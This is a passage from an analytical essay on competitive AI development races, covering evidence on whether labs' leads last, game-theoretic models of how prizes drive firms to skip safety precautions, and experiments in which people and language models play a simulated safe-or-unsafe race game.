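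Revenue shares have moved quickly as well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a firm with a third of its rival's revenue would nearly catch up within a year. OpenAI's early lead in sales evidently did not lock customers in. But Todd adds that revenue pays for more computing power, so a firm that gains customers now may become harder to overtake.

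Copying also limits what a leader can charge. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60 percent as much. Sytsma (2026) notes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of matching a given capability tends to fall over time as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A leading firm that has to cut its prices to compete with cheap substitutes has less to spend on hardware, which makes it harder to maintain its lead through reinvestment.

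All this is good evidence that no firm had a decisive lead in late 2026, and it supports a low q if competition keeps working the same way. It is weaker evidence against the hardware route. In a summary of the RAND study, Sytsma points out that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a capability gap without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

### Signs that a lead could begin to last

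The best evidence for self-reinforcing progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

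Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

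Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Effective research labor inside the company has probably grown much more than the headline speed-up in overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, effective labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra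 puts the increase needed by now at about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

Under the same assumption, a firm with twice its rival's computing power for experiments and equally good AI researchers would improve its algorithms about 40 percent faster. When AI makes research labor plentiful, computing power becomes the scarce input, and it is slow to build. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center, far longer than the few months it takes to match a model. This is a reason to expect leads to last longer once AI does most of the research. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have enormous amounts of computing power, so the argument better supports a lasting lead for a small group than for one firm.

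Unreleased models also make public rankings less informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Raschka likewise warns that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier in private. A developer could therefore be further ahead than it looks, and rivals can neither copy a system they have never seen nor use it in their own research.

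Even Anthropic noticed an acceleration late, as it has admitted. METR considered it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Firms that plan to wait for clear public evidence before changing q may also notice an acceleration late.

### Old rankings and new feedback

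Frequent overtaking in the past shows that feedback was weak then. Suppose imitation halves any lead every six months until AI research becomes largely automatic, after which leads double every six months. The top position passes from firm to firm before the change, but whichever firm is ahead when it happens stays ahead. A lead equal to three months of progress at the old pace grows to 48 months two years later. The earlier rankings would look the same if the change never came, so they can't be used to predict it.

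However, a firm can accelerate without widening its lead. If Anthropic really made two years of progress in the year to October 2026, a rival that kept to the old pace would have made only one. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch's index that month. Either OpenAI had also accelerated, or it had started the year far ahead, or much of Anthropic's gain was in models it had not released. The first explanation seems the most likely, since other developers also use AI in their research and can learn from what Anthropic sells.

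If a rival's progress accelerates in the same way as the leader's, but three months later, the rival stays three months behind. Because progress is now faster, three months amounts to a larger technological lead than before. It might be enough to win the prize, but only if the leader uses the time to do something its rival cannot undo. To get more than three months ahead, the leader needs an advantage that the rival doesn't also gain, such as computing power it cannot buy or a method it cannot discover.

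A firm with a q of 10 percent should therefore lower it only slightly because of past overtaking. If the firm thinks this much overtaking was 95 percent likely with no prize, and 90 percent likely if leads start to last only in the future, q falls to 9.5 percent. In the three-firm example, spending drops from $22 billion to $21 billion per firm.

METR's finding could matter more. If the firm thinks such an acceleration is twice as likely with a prize as without one, q rises from 10 to about 18 percent, and spending rises to about $38 billion. But if it expects every serious rival to speed up by the same amount, the finding is about equally likely either way, and q should stay near 10 percent. METR published its estimate, so all three firms can make the same adjustment. If they all read it as a sign that leads will last, their total spending rises from $66 billion to about $115 billion, even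 if none of them has gained on the others.

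## Income in every round and a prize at the end

A firm that believes in a lasting lead also has to judge how soon anyone could gain one. If that prize is six months away, it may be worth more than anything the firm could sell in the meantime, but if it is ten years away, the firm must also consider ten years of market revenue. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which this timing matters, because firms earn market income in every round and also compete for a prize at the end.

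### A race in steps

Two firms must each complete W development steps. In every round they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete all the steps takes a prize B. If they finish together, they split the prize. The benefit b corresponds to the market part of the hybrid payoff, and B to the decisive-advantage prize.

A firm that plays safe follows safety and ethical precautions, which cost it c per round, and completes one step per round. A firm that plays unsafe skips the precautions and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is p for a firm that always plays unsafe, half of p for one that does so half the time, and zero for one that never does.

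In most of their examples, Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. Two safe firms then each get 2 from the market and keep 1 after paying for precautions. If only one firm plays unsafe, it has 60 percent of the combined speed, so it gets 2.4. Its rival gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6.

| Income per round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Firm plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

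A firm earns more in every round by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe firms also earn more than two safe ones, because neither pays for precautions. The only reason to play safe is the risk of a setback.

### How near the finish is

Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and measure all payoffs per round. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a round, 25 times as much as the whole market. If it takes a million steps, the same prize is worth 0.01 a round, and the firms can practically ignore it.

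The table below shows how this affects two firms that each stick to one policy, when always playing unsafe carries a 60 percent risk of a setback.

| Average payoff per round | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 1.00 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 61 | 0.97 |
| Both unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |

In the short race, each firm does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both played safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the long race, a firm does best to match its rival, so if both play safe, neither has a reason to switch.

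The prize, the market and the danger are the same in both races. A firm that comes to believe the finish is near therefore has a reason to take more risks, even if its estimate of the prize has not changed. Han and colleagues treat W as fixed but acknowledge that talk about how close advanced AI is might affect how firms behave.

If a firm is unsure of the prize and gives it a probability q, it expects qB/W per round from it. A certain prize 2,000 steps away and a 5 percent chance of the same prize 100 steps away are both worth 5 a round, more than the 4 a round from the market.

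### Two thresholds

When the prize is worth far more than the market, two simple conditions describe the race. Two safe firms get B/2W each per round. Two unsafe firms finish sooner, so each gets s times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by playing safe if (1 − p)s is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

The other condition concerns which policy will spread. Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 players who meet in pairs, compare their results, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In a large population of this kind, a policy tends to replace another if it earns more on average against an even mix of the two. A safe player gets B/2W against another safe player and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets sB/W against a safe player and sB/2W against an unsafe one, in both cases only if it avoids a setback. Adding up each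 player's payoffs shows that safe play spreads if 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent, which gives three zones.

| Risk of a setback | Better for both firms | Policy that spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

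Han and colleagues argue that regulators should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone. Firms in the compliance zone are careful without enforcement, and a safety rule would make firms in the innovation zone worse off. But Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff of the players in the race, which leaves out people who might be harmed by a setback but had no stake in the prize. This weakens the case for leaving firms alone in the innovation zone.

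Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize. Once the prize dominates market income, doubling it doubles the payoff from every policy, so the choice between policies stays the same. In this model, a larger prize makes firms less careful mainly by moving them from a race dominated by market income to one dominated by the prize. A nearer finish also causes this shift.

The innovation zone depends on how the model treats time. Two unsafe firms win no more than two safe ones, but they finish in two thirds of the time, so measuring payoffs per round makes the prize worth one and a half times as much to them. That is reasonable if firms are impatient or can start another equally valuable race as soon as this one ends. It is less reasonable for a decisive advantage, which a firm could win only once. If firms cared about their total winnings instead, two firms in the 100-step race would do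 better by both playing safe at any risk above about 1 percent. The innovation zone would almost disappear, and the dilemma zone would run from about 1 percent to about 66 percent.

### Retaliation, detection and more rivals

Some firms might start out careful and cut corners only if a rival does. Han and colleagues include such a policy, which plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. It does little good in a short race, because the unsafe firm gains half a step in the first round, the other firm never catches up, and the prize goes to the leader.

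Retaliation works much better in a long race because a firm that copies its rival quickly regains its half of the market. Without outside monitoring, this conditional policy spreads at the expense of unsafe play if the risk of a setback is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 78 percent, therefore, safe play does well in long races and unsafe play does well in short ones. At a risk of 60 percent, the switch occurs at about 2,900 steps, when the prize is worth about 3.5 per round, slightly less than the market.

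The long race also has the opposite dilemma. Two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones as long as the risk is below 50 percent, so between 25 and 50 percent the firms end up more careful than would be most profitable for them. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases. This conclusion depends on their payoffs, in which a conditional firm that copies an unsafe rival faces no risk of a setback because it loses the race, even though it plays unsafe in almost every round. In a variant where both firms lose everything in a setback, the 25 percent threshold rises to 50 percent and this dilemma disappears.

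Monitoring is also much more effective in a long race. In Han and colleagues' model, regulators or customers have some chance of catching a firm that plays unsafe, and a caught firm loses its market income for that round. In the short race of 100 steps, an unsafe firm facing a safe rival makes about 152 a round before allowing for setbacks, but only 2.4 of that comes from the market, so catching it every time would hardly change its choice. Han and colleagues find that the short race also stays the same if a caught firm loses its market income in all later rounds. A penalty would have to reduce the prize or the chance of winning it to make a difference in the short race.

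More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With N firms, the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1/(N·H·s)

where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For five firms it is about 94 percent, compared with 78 percent for two, while the lower threshold stays at 33 percent. In a larger group, it is more likely that at least one firm will cut corners, and one is enough to take the prize from everyone who was careful.

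Who competes with whom may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models players who race only against their neighbors in a network. Placing players on a grid, with four neighbors each, changed almost nothing. But when a few players had very many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races. The leading AI developers all compete with one another, so the original model, in which any player may meet any other, probably describes them better.

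The population of imitators is a poor description of a handful of AI companies, which can work out what to do without copying whoever did well last time. But the upper threshold also makes sense without imitation. If a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or not, safe play gives it the higher average payoff only above 78 percent.

### Prizes along the way

In the Han model, a firm that falls behind still collects its share of the market. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) helps to show whether such income also keeps the firm in the race for the final prize. In its model, two players fight a series of battles, and the first to win a given number takes an overall prize. Each battle is an all-pay auction, so the higher spender always wins. The winner of a battle may also receive a smaller prize immediately. In research and development, this could be a cost saving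 in the firm's other production.

Suppose the overall prize is worth 90 to each player. If there are no prizes for single battles, the players together spend 90 on average in the first battle. The loser then gives up, and the winner takes the remaining battles without spending anything. This resembles the patent race in which a follower drops out as soon as the leader has a small head start.

A prize of 10 for each battle changes what happens after the first battle. The figures below are calculated from formulas in Konrad and Kovenock's 2006 working paper of the same title.

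| State of the contest | Average total spending, no battle prizes | Average total spending, battle prize of 10 | Trailing player's chance of winning the battle, with the battle prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 90 | 100 | 50% |
| One win apart | 0 | 5.5 | 5% |
| Two or more wins apart | 0 | 10 | 50% |

A player has a better chance of winning the next battle when it is two wins behind than when it is one behind, because the leader has less to lose in that battle. A player who is one behind would draw level by winning, but that is worth nothing on average, because the two players would then spend as much as they can expect to win. The trailing player is therefore fighting only for the 10, while the leader is fighting for the 10 and to protect a lead worth 90. When the gap is two, the leader would still be ahead after a loss, so both players are fighting only for the 10, on equal terms.

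The battle prizes keep the trailing player spending, but they do much less to improve its chances of winning overall. If three wins are needed, a player who is two behind must win three battles in a row, with chances of 50, 5 and 50 percent, so its overall chance is about 1 percent. The player who wins the first battle wins the overall prize about 96 percent of the time. If each battle were worth 90, as much as the overall prize, a player two behind would have about a 6 percent chance of winning overall.

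Konrad and Kovenock emphasize that even a large lead does not fully discourage the other side. But hard competition for customers among several AI companies would not be good evidence that they all still had a serious chance at a decisive advantage. The 5 percent figure depends on the rule that the higher spender always wins. If luck mattered more in each battle, a player who was one behind would probably have a better chance.

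Long contests can also become very expensive. Money spent on past battles can't be recovered, so a player still in contention may be willing to spend up to the full value of the prize again. In a contest that takes n wins, one player's total spending can approach n times the overall prize if the players are almost equal and there are no battle prizes. This is very unlikely, and the players' average combined spending never exceeds the prize. Still, a firm that spends more than it could have won did not necessarily plan badly.

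### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the Han model on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others dropped out or ran out of time. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development and earned 1, 0.6, 2.4 or 2, the same incomes as in the Han model. A safe choice moved the company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half.

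This race ended at random instead of at a finishing line. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then lose all their earnings from the race in a setback, a risk that losers didn't face. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and applied in full only to a player who had chosen unsafe in every round.

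For players who always make the same choice, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, playing unsafe is always better. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best to match the rival, and both do much better if both play safe. Even then, a player who always plays safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses unsafe once and safe eight times faces a 10 percent risk. Against a rival who always plays safe, this player finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize, and gets an average payoff of about 99 instead of 59.

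Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict their play.

The same authors also analyzed an evolutionary model with four policies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models in the same game, gives the rates of unsafe play that the evolutionary model predicts when players reliably copy the policy with the highest payoff.

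| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe choices | Observed from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People's behavior did not change nearly as sharply as the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by assuming that players often behave at random and respond only weakly to payoffs. That assumption may be right, but it means the model's incentives explain little of what players do.

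People played unsafe somewhat more often at 10 percent risk than at the higher risks, and the difference was barely statistically significant in simple comparisons. However, the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About two thirds of its members came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in analyses that accounted for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of players.

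### Rivals' moves and falling behind

The finding in the study's title comes from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns that the researchers had not committed to testing in advance. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, as estimated in a fairly simple statistical model. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time. People who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

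The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed model, when both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. The effect also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen unsafe while their rival chose safe. If anything, these players were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again the further ahead they were.

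Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make each player's choices appear to follow the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis accounts for this by allowing each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large as in the most detailed model, and neither it nor the effect of being ahead was statistically significant. They warn against treating these associations as causes. A cautious conclusion is that people probably respond to a rival's corner-cutting with their own, and may do so more when they are behind.

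The prize was 100 points in every race, so the experiment does not show whether a larger prize makes people take more risks or what would happen with no prize. The 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues also kept the prize amount constant, and its subjects had no safety precautions to skip.

The theory makes a prediction that would be simple to test. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent and a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice raises a player's average payoff by about 0.7 points if there is no prize and by about 44 points if the prize is 100. If people respond to the prize as the hybrid payoff implies, they should play unsafe far more often when it is offered. An experimenter could also keep the prize at 100 and change how long races usually last, to see whether people take more risks when the end is near.

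### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game. They first checked whether a model could follow it. This was sensible because a model can give a properly formatted answer without understanding the situation. They asked one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the game and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
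| Look up the income from one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model got the rules right but could not keep track of a race. Its play also depended on wording that should not have mattered. The researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game with several stories. The choice of story changed how the model played when P stood for safe, but not when Q did. In a separate check on this version of the game, the model updated the state correctly only 12.5 percent of the time, so its choices there are weak evidence about strategy.

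The main comparison used seven other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first five rounds, unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with people at 56 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 made the unsafe choice 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. Pham and colleagues break down the results by risk for the other five models.

| Unsafe choices by maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
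|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average of 33 percent does not describe its behavior in any of its races. Each model played against a copy of itself, and such a pair earns more by always choosing unsafe than by always choosing safe at the lowest risk, but less at the highest. Claude Opus 5's choices fit this pattern, but that does not show that it calculated the payoffs, and Pham and colleagues did not report a comprehension audit for it.

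GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but played differently. The rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor of a person's next choice, yet it hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. People also differed much more from one another. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people appeared in all eleven and Claude Opus 5 in only two. A group of language models would therefore be a poor substitute for a group of human subjects, even if the averages matched.

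Pham and colleagues added a short description to the prompt, telling models that they were executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The descriptions probably worked as instructions, so the results are better evidence of how readily these models take on a role than of any risk preference of their own.

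The researchers also ran small trials with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Each figure comes from 30 races. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt length, so the trials cannot confirm the Han model's prediction that more rivals make careful play harder to sustain.

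When GPT-5-nano had no assigned attitude to risk, it chose unsafe more often in last place (33 percent) than in the lead (20 percent), as expected if falling behind encourages risk-taking. With the bolder descriptions, it chose unsafe more often in the lead. Pham and colleagues point out that this may reflect which players get into the lead, since unsafe choices put them there. The same problem makes it hard to measure how falling behind affects people.

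Pham and colleagues also kept the prize at 100 throughout. Language models would be cheap subjects for an experiment that varied the prize, but the results would mean little unless tests first showed that the models could follow the race.

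## What the prize does to safety

In the race experiments, a setback wiped out only the earnings of the player it hit. But a catastrophe caused by advanced AI might destroy every firm's business, along with much else, so a firm that cuts corners also endangers its rivals. In that case, how careful a firm is depends largely on what it would lose by finishing second.

### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

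A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Anything that makes losing worse raises enmity, whether it is hatred of the rival or a prize that only the winner gets.

Suppose the teams do not know how skilled they or their rivals are, only that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. If all n teams choose the same s, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

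s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution exactly makes up for the largest possible gap in skill. Two teams with an enmity of 1 then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If their enmity is 0.5, they take every precaution.

The hybrid payoff determines the value of enmity. In the earlier example, three firms share a $9 billion market and may win a $900 billion prize. Suppose each firm keeps its $3 billion of market revenue if any firm succeeds, and the winner also expects qD from the prize. Enmity is then qD/(3 + qD), where D is in billions of dollars. The table uses µ = 1.

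| Belief in the prize (q) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.34 | 66% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 67% |

Firms take full precautions until they think there is about a 0.17 percent chance of a prize. Safety then falls quickly, and most of the loss occurs while firms still think the chance is slight. Safety never drops below a third, because a disaster would also destroy the prize. Under the earlier formula, spending keeps rising in proportion to qD.

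The teams also become more dangerous when they know more about their skills. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 2, so skill matters more than risk-taking. If nobody knows anyone's skill, both teams choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If everyone's skill is public, the chance is 42 percent, because the leader has to take enough risk itself to discourage the runner-up from gambling. The leader's safety level is the gap in skill divided by the enmity, e, so it is less safe when the teams are closer in skill. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information, but having no information is never more dangerous than either.

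AI companies resemble the public case, since anyone can compare their models' scores. The formula predicts that two evenly matched leaders, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in October 2026, would take almost no precautions. Real developers do spend money on safety, so the formula is more useful for identifying which changes make a race more dangerous than for estimating how dangerous it is.

### One more month of delay

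The teams in that model choose how careful to be but cannot control how long the race lasts. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each AI lab chooses its pace. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a constant share of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

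Danger in this model is a hazard rate, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. More capable AI and faster progress raise this rate, while safety knowledge, which builds up month by month, lowers it. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at that level. Slowing down helps only if the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the risk from the longer exposure. If safety research taught the labs nothing, they would have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

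A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has a base value B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time would win 55 percent of the time.

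In Gan's model, the base value B is fixed rather than a share of a market that the labs compete for, and income from serving customers does not count toward the payoff. The model therefore includes only the prize part of the hybrid payoff, without the competition for market share.

Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers taking another month. Let M be the amount by which total hazard over the period would fall if every lab took that month. Each lab causes 1/N of the danger, so one lab's delay cuts the total by only M/N, and the lab's expected payoff rises by that proportion. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount rate, because its reward arrives later. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. That chance falls by κ(N − 1)/N², which reduces the lab's payoff by the proportion κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs could own, or Π/(Π + NB). The lab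 accepts the delay if

M/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the condition

M ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth three times B, which makes π one half. The right-hand side is then 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the 7.5 percent term would be zero and the labs would accept any delay worth at least 0.75 percent a month.

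A rule that slows every lab equally lowers the requirement further, to 0.25 percent. Because all the labs delay together, the rule achieves the whole reduction M and leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged. Gan chooses the rule that is best for the labs. But people outside the industry would lose more in a catastrophe than the labs' own value, so they might want an even slower pace.

Suppose the labs have a 25 percent chance of getting through the period safely. A relative increase of 8.3 percent would raise that chance to about 27 percent. Racing labs would refuse to delay another month for a smaller increase.

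| Case | Smallest worthwhile M, per month | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, κ halved | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, κ doubled | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

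The research shares in the last two rows are tiny because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A lab that cut its research share from 50 to 25 percent would finish only about four months later, so a long delay requires almost stopping research at first.

Doubling κ has less effect than halving it because the labs reach the most they can put into research, which is 95 percent of their computing power, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety. Changing the prize has a similar effect. The chance of catastrophe is 49 percent if the prize is worth as much as B and 81 percent if it is worth nine times B.

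As with spending, a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 30 times B would produce the same race. If all three labs believe they have that chance but there is no prize, the chance of catastrophe is still 75 percent, compared with 12 percent if they had known there was none. Their false belief endangers everyone else as well as costing the firms money.

More labs make the race faster. In Gan's comparison, with the same prize, two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research and four put in 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 percent. Gan assumes that adding labs does not add danger if they all keep the same pace, so the added risk comes from their incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

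Labs also respond to better safety by going faster. If Gan's labs had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would put all the remaining 75 percent into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

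### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan calculated these figures from assumptions, so they are not evidence that real labs feel a pull of 8.3 percent a month. The 18-month period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. At that pace, another month of delay is worth 8.3 percent in the model. Discounting and the labs' disregard for the danger to one another could explain refusing a month's delay worth at most 0.75 percent, so Gan chose the value of κ that made up the difference. The calculation shows how much the contest would have to matter if labs behaved this way.

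The assumed pace also doesn't determine the prize's size and the importance of speed separately, because κ and π appear only as a product. A small prize that nearly always goes to the fastest lab could produce the same race as a large prize won mostly by luck.

How much of the danger is due to the prize depends on which cause of racing a regulator removes first. The labs race both to win the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. In the table, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest for the prize achieves 63 of them, or 91 percent. If a regulator first corrected the labs' undercounting, perhaps by making each lab bear the full expected cost of its own risks, the smallest worthwhile M would fall to 2.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the contest would then lower that chance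 to 6 percent, a step that accounts for 39 percent of the total reduction.

Both figures are correct because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept a given loss of odds only if M is three times as large. Averaging over the two orders attributes 65 percent of the extra danger to the contest. This is a reasonable way to divide the danger between the two causes, but it does not predict what any single reform would achieve.

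The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the extra danger if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, labs would exceed the assumed pace even without a contest for the prize, because the danger would be too small to justify waiting.

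According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of the danger of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not directly comparable because the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed race, which would probably have raised their answers. Still, someone who thinks the danger is that low should not attribute most of the speed to the prize.

### Rivalry over shares alone

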